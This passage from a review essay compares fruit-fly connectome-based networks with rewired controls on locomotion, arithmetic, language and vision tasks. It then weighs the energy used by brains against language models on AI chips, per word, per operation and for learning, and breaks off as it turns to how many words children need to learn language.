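Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used the FlyWire map to control a simulated fly body. Signals from the body and eyes enter through the fly's sensory neurons, pass along the mapped connections, and leave through the neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Synapse counts fix the strength of each connection. Training adjusts the rule by which neurons update their activity, a short list of numbers describing each neuron, and the parts that translate between body and brain.

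The network first learned to imitate an ordinary network that could already control the body, then trained further with reinforcement learning. During imitation, the network with the real wiring needed fewer updates than any of the alternatives to reach a given error. The table gives the average error, in degrees, in the fly's heading after all training. The fastest turn is slightly more than one full rotation per second.

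| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turning, 4 rad/s | Turning, 7 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring with synapse counts | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Real wiring, all connections equal | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |
| Fully random graph | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |

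On the fastest turn, the random graph's error is 15 times that of the real wiring, while the degree-preserving control's error is only 1.6 times as large. The second comparison is still not quite fair, because Jin and colleagues gave all connections in the rewired network equal strength. When the real wiring is also given equal strengths, the ratio falls to 1.2, and the gap stays between 1.9 and 2.9 degrees in all four conditions. The advantage that Jin and colleagues attribute to the fly's structure therefore grows with task difficulty only because of the synapse counts.

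The comparison with the ordinary network is less informative. All the networks imitated an expert that was also an ordinary network with the same four layers of 512 neurons, so such a network can evidently learn to make the fly walk. The connectome model also took longer to compute each step and used more memory than ordinary controllers.

In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) tried tasks that no fly has faced, unlike walking, which fly brains evolved to do. They used MaleCNS, the wiring map of the male fly, only to decide which neurons connect. They gave each of the 25.6 million connections one random starting weight, then trained the weights by gradient descent. The connections into and out of the network stayed fixed, so all the learning had to happen within the fly's wiring.

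One task was to add two numbers with a sum of at most 100. There are 5,151 such problems, and each network trained on 3,584 of them. Cho and colleagues kept pairs such as 38 + 45 and 45 + 38 in the same group, so a network couldn't solve a new problem by memorising its reverse. On 792 new problems, the network with the real wiring scored an average of 92.77 per cent over four training runs. Three degree-preserving rewired networks averaged 67.93 per cent over eight runs. Scores varied a lot between runs, and the worst run with the real wiring reached 78.79 per cent.

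In the language task, the network received simulated touches, tastes and movements on the fly's legs and had to describe them with a vocabulary of 100 words. The test used pairs of scenes with the same two events in opposite orders, and a correct description of each scene. The network passed a pair only if both matching combinations of scene and description scored higher than both mismatched ones. Four of the 24 possible orderings of the four scores meet this condition, so random scores would pass one time in six.

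Averaged over four arbitrary choices of which neurons receive words and give answers, the real wiring passed 61.59 per cent of the time and the rewired networks 44.17 per cent. For one of those choices, Cho and colleagues compared the real wiring with 20 rewired networks. The real wiring scored 71.35 per cent, while the rewired networks averaged 46.56 per cent and the best of them scored 58.85 per cent. If the real wiring were no different from a random rewiring, it would rank first among the 21 networks about 5 per cent of the time.

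The rewiring in these controls was thorough, leaving less than 1 per cent of the original connections, but it also removed most two-way connections. In the fly, about 30 per cent of connections have a partner that runs the opposite way, compared with 0.5 per cent after rewiring. A random network with many two-way connections might do just as well as the fly's. Cho and colleagues suggest controls that preserve two-way connections, which would show whether the fly's particular wiring matters.

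They also trained a fully connected network with the same number of weights but only 5,058 neurons. It passed the language test 8.72 per cent of the time, worse than random scores would do. It had far fewer neurons than the fly network and used the same training settings, so its failure is weak evidence of what a well-designed dense network could do.

### When random wiring does better

The results so far are based on the number of connections, not their length. Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, measured length too. They attached a model of the fly's eye to the FlyWire map, let signals travel for three steps, and read the answer from the Kenyon cells, which are neurons in a part of the fly's brain called the mushroom body. Training could change a connection's strength but could not raise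 it above the number of synapses that connection has in the real fly.

They estimated the total wiring cost as

L = Σ d·s

where d is the distance between the cell bodies of two connected neurons, s is the number of synapses between them, and the sum runs over all connected pairs. They then compared the fly with four randomised networks:

- Unconstrained. Each neuron keeps its number of outgoing connections, but they can go anywhere. The total length rises far above the fly's.
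- Pruned. The program starts from the unconstrained network and removes connections until the total length equals the fly's. The remaining connections are longer on average.
- Distance-matched. Synapses move only between pairs of neurons that are about equally far apart, so there are as many short and long links as in the fly.
- Strength-shuffled. Each neuron keeps its partners, but the number of synapses it makes with each one changes.

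All five networks could tell blue from yellow almost perfectly, and the one with the fly's real wiring got 92 per cent right even before training. Telling circles from stars was harder, because the networks trained on shapes in the left half of the visual field and had to recognise them in the right half. The fly-wired network scored 64 per cent and the unconstrained network 70 per cent. On this task, and when judging which of two colours had more dots, the unconstrained and pruned networks did best. The fly-wired network came next, ahead of the distance-matched and strength-shuffled networks.

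Correig-Fraga and colleagues conclude that the fly's wiring is the most accurate at its own wiring cost. Their results support a narrower claim, that it is the most accurate among networks with the same mix of short and long connections, because the pruned network had the same total length and was more accurate. Requiring the same mix may be reasonable, since long fibres use energy and connecting distant neurons takes more complicated growth rules, which a small genome has little room for. But the measured wiring cost, L, doesn't include energy use or the complexity of the growth rules.

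The design of the test may also favour random wiring. Long connections carry activity to nearly every neuron by the second step, which is a big advantage when there are only three steps. The Kenyon cells are best known for learning about smells, so the fly may not have evolved to send them information about shapes. With only one network of each random type, it is hard to know how much the scores would vary.

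Smaller studies have also given mixed results. Cho and colleagues cite work by McAllister and others in which small pieces of the fly connectome performed about as well as random networks. The pieces did perform better relative to the strength of their connections, and they tolerated the loss of neurons better.

### A simulated fly without training

Training can hide weaknesses in the measured wiring by adjusting the network's other parameters to compensate. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, avoided this by not training their network. They simulated 172,433 neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord, with 11.75 million connections and 35.7 million synapses. Each neuron adds up incoming pulses, slowly loses charge, and fires when its voltage rises from −52 to −45 millivolts. With their settings,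 a resting neuron fires only when about 160 excitatory synapses are active at once.

They first checked 15 pathways with known functions. For example, sugar sensors should drive the muscle that extends the fly's mouthparts. Seven pathways worked as in the animal and stopped working after rewiring. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2 per cent of its target's incoming synapses. Some failures point to gaps in the connectome. For instance, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump signals partly through electrical junctions, which the connectome doesn't include.

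The researchers then put the network into a simulated body and let 20 flies search for 32 odour sources among walls. With the real wiring, the flies reached 95 per cent of the sources. With a rewired network that kept every neuron's number of connections, and whether each one excites or inhibits, they reached 18 per cent. A random walk at the same speed would have found 7 per cent. When the researchers replayed the leg commands from successful runs with a slightly different starting direction and no sensory feedback, the flies reached 2 per cent.

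In the tests that gave 95 and 18 per cent, the turning direction came from a rule that the researchers wrote by hand, not from the connectome. The rule compares the odour on the left and right and multiplies the difference by a single number from the network, which is the balance between neurons that promote approach and neurons that promote avoidance. This number was 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 after rewiring. In a separate arena with three sources, the rewired fly found an average of 0.10 sources, but it found 2.55 when the researchers fixed the number at 1.44 by hand. The rewired fly's main problem was therefore that its signal to approach was too weak.

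The signal may plausibly be weak because rewiring scatters synapses from related neurons. In the real brain, many of these synapses meet on the same target and can together push it past its threshold. In the rewired network, the mushroom body fell almost silent. Stronger synapses might have restored its activity, but Minnick and colleagues did not tune synapse strength for the rewired network. They took all their settings from an earlier model of the fly brain, whose developers had chosen a strength that made the sugar pathway work with real wiring.

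### Starting weights that favour the real wiring

Settings that suit one wiring can put another at a disadvantage, and two critical studies tested how much this matters. Both used the fly visual model, which Lappalainen and others published in 2024. It has 45,669 neurons of 65 types, wired like the part of the fly's brain that processes vision. Neurons of the same type share their settings, so gradient descent trains only 734 numbers.

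Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, tested whether a fly's brain wiring helps a network tell in which direction an edge is moving. When networks with the real wiring and a fully random graph both started from values already trained with the real wiring, their losses after five training steps were 0.514 and 0.698. When both started from the same untrained values, the gap shrank from 0.184 to −0.002. The real wiring still had slightly lower activity, which would matter for energy use, but this advantage disappeared when a degree-preserving control replaced the random graph.

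The study shows convincingly that the starting values caused the original gap. It is much weaker evidence on whether the wiring helps in the long run, because its networks were trained for only five or ten steps, compared with about 250,000 for the published models. The networks may not have learned anything yet. The target is a pair of numbers, the cosine and sine of the direction, so if the loss averages the squared errors of the two, a network that always output zero would have a loss of 0.5. The degree-preserving control also left at least two-thirds of the original wiring in place, because Dhiman made only 0.17 swaps per connection and each swap changes two connections.

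Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, studied the same bias with a control whose ability is known in advance. Liu rotated every connection pattern in the visual model by 180 degrees. This mirrored network is as good as the original in principle, because with the same settings it processes a rotated video just as the original processes the normal one. It only needs a new final stage that reverses the directions it outputs. Liu ran the original on rotated videos to calculate an error that the mirrored network can certainly achieve. This error was between 0.05 and 0.23 above the original's, with a median of 0.07.

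In a second control, Liu shuffled the synapse counts across positions, which destroys the patterns that let neurons detect motion. The table gives the median errors in estimating motion in film clips. Answering "no motion" everywhere would give an error of 5.77.

| Wiring | Settings copied from the real network | After 2,000 more training steps | After 20,000 more steps | Known to be achievable |
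|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 5.25 | 5.26 | 5.33 | 5.25 |
| Mirrored | 7.01 | 5.71 | 5.60 | 5.36 |
| Shuffled positions | 5.74 | 5.50 | 5.47 | not calculated |

With copied settings, the mirrored network indicated motion in the wrong direction and did worse than the shuffled network in all 50 published versions of the model. Further training helped, but the mirrored network still ranked below the shuffled one after 20,000 steps. When Liu extended the training of one version to 100,000 steps, the ranking depended on when training stopped.

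A standard comparison can therefore rank a good wiring below a bad one. This doesn't show that the fly's wiring has no advantage in vision. Testing that would require training each wiring fully from untrained values. Liu didn't do this for the controls, and even the real wiring reached only 5.59 when trained from the beginning, worse than most of the published versions.

### Tuning each wiring separately

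The bias doesn't require any training. Suppose two wirings are equally good on average, and a modeller tries many settings but keeps only those with which the real wiring works well. Some of the kept settings suit the real wiring by luck, and the rewired network doesn't share all of that luck. If the scores follow a bell curve, Liu shows that the real wiring gains a false advantage of

σ(1 − ρ)·λ

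Here σ is the spread of the scores across settings, and ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores. λ increases as the modeller becomes more selective, from about 0.8 when keeping the best half of the settings to about 1.75 when keeping only the best tenth. With a spread of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5, keeping the best tenth creates a false advantage of 0.09. Liu checked this by labelling one scrambled network "real" and comparing it with other scrambled networks of the same kind. The false advantage was about 0.016 in a model of the mushroom body and up to 0.18 in a model of the fly's sense of direction.

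Liu therefore recommends three comparisons. In the usual one, the modeller gives both wirings settings that suit the real one. In a fairer one, the modeller tunes each wiring separately. In the strictest, the modeller does the same but uses only settings that fit independent measurements from living flies.

Some advantages of the measured wiring survived. In the mushroom body, one group of dopamine neurons signals reward and another signals punishment. Keeping their connections separate improved learning by 0.22, 0.40 and 0.22 in the three comparisons, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. In the circuit for the sense of direction, a patch of activity on a ring of neurons represents the fly's heading and has to persist in the dark. The real wiring sustained this activity with 42 per cent of the 400 settings Liu tried, while fully rewired circuits did so with none. Swapping connections only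 between near neighbours also made the circuit worse. No measurements were available for the strictest comparison for this circuit.

Kenyon cells come in three subtypes, and their outputs reach different targets. The real output wiring won by 0.09 against a version that mixed the subtypes in both of the first two comparisons, but lost by 0.09 in the strictest. The result depended on the share of cells responding to a smell that belonged to the α′β′ subtype. The real wiring won when this share was below about 15 per cent and tended to lose when it was above about 22 per cent. Brain imaging suggests that a typical smell activates 30 per cent of the α′β′ cells and 10 and 7 per cent of the other two subtypes. Given the number of cells in each subtype, that would put the α′β′ share at about 44 per cent.

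At α′β′ shares close to that figure, the model with real wiring reached Liu's learning criterion with only one of 120 settings, although real flies learn smells well. Either the model is missing something or the imaging doesn't match the task, so the model's defeat is weak evidence about the fly. Separate tuning didn't reveal this problem because the best settings for the real wiring had unrealistically low α′β′ shares.

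Among the favourable studies, this criticism applies most to the untrained simulation, because both of its wirings used settings that came from the real wiring. It applies less to the walking, addition and language results, because the researchers trained each wiring separately. But they used the same learning rates and other such training choices for every wiring, and better choices for the rewired networks might narrow the gaps.

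### Evolved structure combined with training

The walking, addition, language and visual-task networks all learned by gradient descent. The experiments compare gradient descent on evolved wiring with gradient descent on scrambled wiring, not evolution with gradient descent. When a network with the connectome's wiring does better, it means that evolution supplied a useful starting structure, and training then found good weights within it.

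A scrambled fly brain is also a poor substitute for the networks engineers build. Engineers don't choose connections at random, and training can effectively remove a connection from a dense network by setting its weight near zero. To test whether evolved structure is better than anything gradient descent produces, researchers would have to compare a connectome with networks whose architecture suits the task, and spend equal effort tuning both. The ordinary network in the walking study and the dense network in the language study are the closest to such a comparison, but neither is a strong baseline.

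Training can also make up for bad wiring. Liu cites work by Yad and Nabila in which a shuffled version of the fly's direction circuit could hold a heading after training had adjusted each neuron separately, though it didn't use a ring to do so. Good wiring seems to matter most when training can adjust only a few parameters.

There is fairly strong evidence that the fly's wiring contains useful structure beyond the number of connections each neuron has. The evidence is strongest for circuits used for the task they evolved for, such as sensing direction. The addition and language results suggest that some of the structure is useful more widely, but they come from one animal and two artificial tasks. None of the studies shows that the fly's wiring is the best possible, and on shapes and dots a random network with the same total wiring length did better.

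There is very little evidence for mammals. Liu describes a study by Bertamini and others that used maps of human brains as fixed networks. These maps show links between whole regions, not single neurons. Networks based on adult brains had an advantage over the controls, but 28 to 75 per cent of it came from which links were strong, not from which regions were linked. Networks based on newborn brains had an advantage due to wiring, but an artificial network with mostly local links and a few long-range shortcuts matched it.

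We can conclude even less from these studies about large AI models. The biggest trained network in them has 25.6 million weights, about a ten-thousandth as many as a language model with 250 billion. It learned sums up to 100 or sentences from a 100-word vocabulary. Nobody has shown that fly wiring would help a network predict ordinary text, or that its advantage over a rewired control would persist with far more weights and data.

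### Copying a principle instead of a map

Engineers can also borrow a general feature of brain wiring without copying a particular brain. *Topographical sparse mapping* (Kamelian Rad, Neri and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Surrey, uses one from the visual system, where neighbouring cells in the retina connect to neighbouring cells at the next stage and each cell has few connections. In many artificial networks, by contrast, every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. Petrova (2025) describes the research in *The secret to sustainable AI may have been in our brains all along*.

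The Surrey method connects each input, such as one pixel, to a single neuron in the next layer, in an orderly sequence. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If the next layer had 1,000 neurons, a dense network would need 784,000 connections, and the Surrey method would need 784. An enhanced version trains for a short time and then removes the weakest connections throughout the network, much as a developing brain prunes its synapses.

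The team tested this on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and two sets of small colour photographs. The enhanced version removed up to 99 per cent of the connections and was about as accurate as the dense network, sometimes more accurate. On the harder set of photographs, which has 100 classes, it was 14 per cent more accurate than the next best sparse method. According to Petrova, the team estimated from the amount of computation that it used less than 1 per cent of the dense network's energy. Actual savings also depend on how much energy the hardware uses for each operation.

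The most important control was a set of networks with a similar number of connections in random places. These were less accurate and trained less stably, so both the orderly layout and the small number of connections helped. The layout may work because nearby pixels in a picture tend to belong together. It applies only to the input layer, and training determines which connections to keep in the rest of the network. The tests used simple layered networks on small images, and the researchers have not yet shown similar savings in large language models.

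## The energy used by brains and by AI hardware

The hardware a network runs on affects how much energy it uses, whether or not the network is sparse, and this complicates any comparison with brains. In this section, "efficient" means using little energy to do a task or to learn one.

People usually compare the human brain's 20 watts with the hundreds of watts that a single AI chip draws. A watt is one joule per second, so it measures how fast a system uses energy but not how much it produces in that time. A chip that draws 600 watts uses 30 times as much power as a brain, but if it produces 2,000 words a second while a person says three or four, it uses far less energy per word.

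In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) call brains "by far the most energy efficient computing devices" we know. They point out that the human brain uses less than a millionth of the power of the world's largest supercomputer. This comparison leaves out how much work each does per second.

### Energy per word

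Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, a review from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, takes the amount of work into account. People typically speak about 200 words a minute, so a brain uses

20 joules per second × 60 seconds ÷ 200 words = 6 joules per word

The brain uses 12 joules per word when a person speaks slowly, at 100 words a minute, and 4 joules per word when they speak quickly, at 300. Olin-Ammentorp compared these figures with the energy use of 12 language models, counting two tokens per word, and found that the models used clearly less energy per word.

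The figures for the models come from Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, who measured the energy chips use while serving a full load of requests. Many other estimates assume that a chip always draws its maximum rated power. In their tests, this assumption overstated energy use by up to 4.1 times.

The same group later measured newer models in *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They ran Qwen 3 32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, on one Nvidia B200 chip. In ordinary chat, it used 0.151 joules per token, or about 0.3 joules per word. An average answer took 95 joules, which would run a brain for less than five seconds. A person would need about a minute and a half to say that many words, and their brain would use about 1,900 joules in that time.

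The model loses much of this advantage when it reasons at length before it answers. On difficult problems, it wrote 7,035 tokens on average instead of 627, and each token took about twice as much energy. The average response used 2,192 joules, as much as a brain uses in almost two minutes.

### What to count

These results depend on what one includes. The table shows the energy per word under several assumptions.

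| What is counted | Joules per word |
|---|---|
| Speaker's whole body, at 100 watts | 30 |
| Speaker's whole brain, at 20 watts | 6 |
| Only the brain's computing and communication, at 3 watts | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B in chat, chip only | 0.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B in chat, with a share of the rest of the data centre | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B with reasoning, if only 300 words are for the user, chip only | 7.3 |

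While someone talks, the brain also sees, hears and keeps the body stable. Olin-Ammentorp counts all the power the brain uses because the brain can't switch these functions off. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025) uses the 3-watt figure, an estimate from 2003, for the power that goes into computing and communication. If we count only that power, the model's advantage in chat shrinks from twentyfold to threefold.

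The chips account for only 50 to 70 per cent of a data centre's energy use, and including the rest brings the model's energy use close to the brain's 0.9 joules. But a strict comparison would also have to leave out the energy a chip uses to stay ready for work.

Nobody can yet replace these rough divisions with direct measurements. Xue, Rezayat and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Shapes the Energy Cost of Neural Tasks* that researchers have rarely measured how much energy a particular task takes in the circuits that perform it.

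Speech is also a questionable unit of work. It suits language models, because producing text is what they do best. Someone who drives through heavy traffic without speaking does a great deal of mental work, but their energy per word would be infinite. Energy per word also ignores the quality of the words. A person who thinks for an hour before writing 100 words uses 720 joules of brain energy per word, and those words may be worth much more than an hour of chat.

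### Energy per operation

Olin-Ammentorp's other estimate counts signals at synapses instead of words. It assumes that the brain has between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, and that each receives a pulse 0.7 times a second on average. Dividing by the brain's power gives

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) × 0.7 ÷ 20 = 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per second per watt

This equals 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. If each signal at a synapse counts as one multiplication, most of the 170 AI chips in Olin-Ammentorp's comparison are less efficient than even the lower figure. Some chips that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed that figure, and Olin-Ammentorp expects that the gap could close within ten years.

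Chips are much less efficient than this when they generate text. Qwen 3 32B needs about 32 billion multiplications per token, one for each weight. At 0.151 joules per token, it performs only about 0.2 trillion multiplications per joule. The brain is therefore between 16 and 165 times as efficient per operation, although it uses 20 times as much energy per word.

In the 0.3 seconds it takes to say a word, between 21 trillion and 210 trillion signals reach the brain's synapses. The model does about 64 billion multiplications per word. On these figures, the model uses less energy per word because it does far fewer operations, not because each one takes less energy.

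A signal at a synapse may also do more than a multiplication. According to *Local processors*, an article on how neurons compute with their branches, the weighted sum in an artificial neuron differs substantially from what the brain does. If one signal did the work of ten multiplications, the brain's figure would rise to between 35 and 350 trillion per joule. Chiel and colleagues think nobody will know the brain's efficiency in these terms until researchers agree on a biological equivalent of a computer operation, which may be hard to define.

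They also cite an estimate, based on detailed simulations of brain cells, that imitating the human brain on existing computers would take far more energy than the United States produces in a year. A computer may be able to do the same tasks as a brain without imitating brain cells, so the estimate is a poor guide to how much energy the tasks require.

### Why chips need many users at once

A chip's low energy per word depends on serving many people at the same time. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of main memory but only 84 megabytes of fast memory close to its arithmetic circuits. A model with 10 billion 8-bit weights takes up 10 gigabytes, so nearly all of it has to stay in main memory. To generate a token, the chip must move every weight to the arithmetic circuits, which takes about 3 milliseconds at the H100's top memory speed and uses a lot of energy.

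Once a weight has arrived, the chip can use it for many requests before fetching the next one. Engineers call this batching. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token as roughly

(m·b + k)/b = m + k/b

where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy for loading the weights once, and m is the extra energy for each request. With one request, the user bears all of k. With 500 requests, each bears a five-hundredth.

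Chung and colleagues found that Qwen 3 32B used 0.209 joules per token with batches of 128 chat requests and 0.151 with batches of 512. These figures fit the formula if k is about 9.9 joules and m is about 0.13. Serving a single user would then take about 10 joules per token, or 20 joules per word, more than three times the brain's 6. This estimate is unreliable because it extrapolates from only two measurements to a much smaller batch, and the true figure could be well below 20 joules per word. But a chip clearly loses much of its advantage over the brain when it serves only one person.

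Batches can't grow indefinitely, because the chip's memory also has to hold information about the text of each request. Long reasoning takes up more of this memory, so at most 128 reasoning requests fitted on the chip, compared with 512 chat requests. That is one reason each reasoning token took more energy. Larger batches also make every user wait longer for each token.

Energy per token also depends on the length of the prompt and the answer. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, tested a small Llama model with 1 billion weights, using batches of 16 requests with prompts of about 4,000 tokens. It used 7.46 joules per token with 10-token answers and 0.72 with 512-token answers. The chip processes the prompt once however long the answer is, so a longer answer spreads that energy over more tokens. But the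 whole batch used about five times as much energy with the long answers, so using less energy per token doesn't always mean using less energy in total.

They also found that batching helps less with long prompts. With 10-token answers, batches of 16 reduced the energy per token by a factor of 6.31 when prompts had 512 tokens, but by a factor of only 1.17 when they had about 4,000. A chip can process all the tokens in a prompt together, so one long prompt already lets it use each weight many times.

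A brain doesn't need batching, because a synapse stores its strength in the same place where it passes on signals. Only the signals have to travel, along axons. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses hold between 59 and 590 terabytes, at about 4.7 bits per synapse. The largest memory among the 170 chips is 288 gigabytes. A brain can use its memory for one stream of experience, with little delay, on 20 watts.

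The brain therefore has the advantage when a system has to react to its own surroundings, as a robot does. No brain can handle hundreds of unrelated requests at once, so data centres have the advantage for that kind of work.

### The energy needed to learn

To estimate how much energy a person needs to learn, Olin-Ammentorp uses the power of the whole body, about 100 watts, because people learn by moving and sensing. Over 25 years this comes to

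100 watts × 25 years × 8,766 hours per year ≈ 22 megawatt-hours

which is about as much as it takes to train a model with 10 billion weights. The brain alone, at 20 watts, would use 4.4 megawatt-hours.

Ten billion weights is small for a language model. According to Olin-Ammentorp, training larger models can take billions of watt-hours. One billion watt-hours would support about 45 people for their first 25 years. These estimates rely on public data, so they may leave out the newest and largest training runs, which could use much more.

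Olin-Ammentorp attributes part of the difference in energy use to the learning method. A brain can change only the regions involved in an experience, while standard training applies gradient descent to all the weights and all the available data.

Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, that the brain uses "orders of magnitude less energy" for learning and adapting over a lifetime. The estimates above support this for a single learner, since a gigawatt-hour is more than 200 times what a brain uses in 25 years. They also point out that a brain's energy use changes little whatever it is doing, and suggest that it saves energy during active tasks by using background processes that resemble rest.

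Learning can also reduce the energy a brain needs later. Xue and colleagues measured glucose inside the neurons of mice and found that the animals used significantly less fuel on a task after learning it. Gradient descent doesn't automatically have this effect. A network that uses every weight in every calculation does as many multiplications after training as before.

However, a developer can copy a trained model for any number of users. If training uses a gigawatt-hour (3.6 trillion joules) and the model gives 10 billion answers before the developer replaces it, training adds 360 joules to each answer. That is almost four times the energy of an average chat answer from Qwen 3 32B. With 100 billion answers, training adds 36 joules to each. A full account would also include experiments and failed runs, which could raise these figures considerably.

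Nobody can copy a person's learning in this way. If someone says 15,000 words a day for 50 years, dividing 22 megawatt-hours among those words adds about 290 joules to each, far more than the 6 joules the brain uses to say it. By that measure, a popular model uses less energy for learning per word than a person does. But the calculation treats the first 25 years of life only as preparation for talking.

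### Altman's comparison

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar argument in an interview at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*. He mentioned 20 years of life and the food a person eats in that time, then added evolution, in which about 100 billion people had to survive and learn before anyone alive today could exist.

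Altman thinks it is unfair to compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question. He would compare a trained model with an educated person, and he said that on that basis AI had probably "already caught up".

Separating learning from use is reasonable, but if a person's energy total includes the energy of human evolution, a language model's should too. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they also depend on those 100 billion lives.

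Altman's claim about single questions is plausible for some questions. In June 2025, he said an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours (1,224 joules), about as much energy as a brain uses in a minute. By that figure, the model would use less energy than the brain on a question that takes someone ten minutes, but more on one that takes two seconds. The figure is OpenAI's own and predates GPT-5, and energy use varies a lot by type of request, such as between chat and reasoning.

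Even if AI uses less energy per question, it can increase total consumption. The brain of a person who asks ChatGPT a question still uses 20 watts while they wait, so the data centre's energy is added to that. People may also ask many questions they would never have tried to answer themselves. Outlook Business reports that Altman accepted that concern about AI's total energy use is fair, because AI use is growing so fast.

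### Is the brain close to the physical limit?

A more dramatic claim appeared in 2026. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency* reported that brain computation needs only 1.26 times the Landauer limit. This limit is the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information:

k·T·ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At body temperature, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

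The claim comes from Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*. They did not measure how much energy the brain uses per bit. They divided the 2003 estimate of 3 watts for computing and communication by a theoretical minimum power of 2.37 watts. Their 2025 preprint shows how they got the minimum:

1. They modelled groups of neurons as spheres and estimated how many different patterns of activity a brain made of such groups could produce.
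2. From this they estimated that the brain can perform up to 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.
3. They assumed that each operation erases 128 bits, and multiplied the total by the Landauer limit.

The estimate in the second step assumes that the timing of activity carries information down to the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, which physicists regard as the shortest meaningful interval. Nobody has shown that neurons can use timing anywhere near this precise. Recording when a pulse occurs within a window of a tenth of a second would take about 7 bits to the nearest millisecond, but about 140 bits to the nearest Planck time.

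A higher estimate of the brain's computation raises the minimum power and so makes the brain look more efficient. Ma and Guo's other method gives a lower estimate, 1.72 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which reduces the minimum to 0.65 watts. The brain would then use 4.6 times the minimum instead of 1.26 times. Ma and Guo call the minimum "merely a rough reference", but they also treat its close match with 3 watts as support for their model. The match is weak support, because the model's own assumptions largely determine the minimum. *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (Wang, 2026), a favourable commentary in the same journal, repeats the result without discussing this problem.

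Estimates of the energy per bit, however, make it very unlikely that the brain works close to the Landauer limit. *Information thermodynamics* (2024) puts the energy for sending one bit through a chemical synapse at about 100,000 kT, more than 100,000 times the limit. *Brain activity and cognition* cites a study of blowflies in which one bit of visual information took about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or roughly 17 million times the limit. These figures are for particular signals and can't represent a whole human brain. Brains may still be much more efficient than computers by this measure, since Ma and Guo put modern chips at about a billion times the limit.

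### How much of the difference is due to gradient descent

The energy a task uses is the number of operations multiplied by the energy per operation. A network's structure and learned weights affect the number of operations, while the energy per operation depends mainly on the hardware and software that run the network. Natural selection shaped both the brain's wiring and the cells that carry its signals, whereas gradient descent changes only the network's weights, not the chip.

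The same trained model can use very different amounts of energy depending on the hardware and software that run it. Chung and colleagues compared Nvidia's B200 with the older H100 under the same limits on response time. The B200 used 35 per cent less energy in the median comparison of language models, but results ranged from 82 per cent less to 53 per cent more. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 typically used 11 per cent less energy with large batches but 30 per cent more with small ones. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) found that better software for running models reduced the energy per token by 25 to 40 per cent.

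Changing the network's structure can save even more energy. In a mixture-of-experts model, engineers divide part of the network into groups of weights called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Chung and colleagues compared Qwen 3 32B with a mixture-of-experts model that has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion per token. The mixture-of-experts model used 3.56 times less energy per token on the same type of chip. *TokenPowerBench* reports a two- to threefold saving compared with ordinary models of similar accuracy. But the unused weights still need memory. A larger mixture-of-experts model, with 22 billion of its 235 billion weights active, used more energy than Qwen 3 32B because it needed more chips.

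Gradient descent can train either kind of model, so it doesn't require every weight to be used in every calculation. The loss doesn't measure energy use, but engineers can choose a structure that saves energy. They can also remove weak connections, as the Surrey team did in its sparse wiring experiments.

Brains save energy in a similar way, because an average neuron fires only about once every 1.4 seconds. Chips like the H100, however, are best at large blocks of multiplications that use every number. Network structures that suit these chips are easier to develop, and their success encourages companies to build more chips of the same kind. Furber (2026), in *Large spiking AI systems*, calls this a "deathly embrace" between AI methods and hardware. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) says that nearly all investment in AI goes into one language-model design running on such chips.

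Neuromorphic chips copy some features of neurons to avoid this pattern. The artificial neurons in Intel's Loihi 2, for example, save power by communicating through brief pulses. Furber cites a language model based on such pulses as evidence that the approach can work for large systems. Olin-Ammentorp doubts that neuromorphic engineers will gain much by making multiplication more efficient, because the chip industry already works hard on that. The review instead recommends placing large amounts of cheap memory next to the circuits that compute, and finding ways for a chip to learn while in use.

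## How much experience brains and trained networks need

A system can run on little power and still need an enormous number of examples to learn. In most of this section, "efficient" means needing little experience to reach a given level of skill. Near the end, it means storing a lot of knowledge in a given number of connections.

### Counting the words

According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), children can learn a language from less than 100 million words. The challenge's organisers use that figure as a rough total for the words a child has encountered by the start of adolescence. It is probably too high, since recordings of young children at home suggest tens of millions by age 12.

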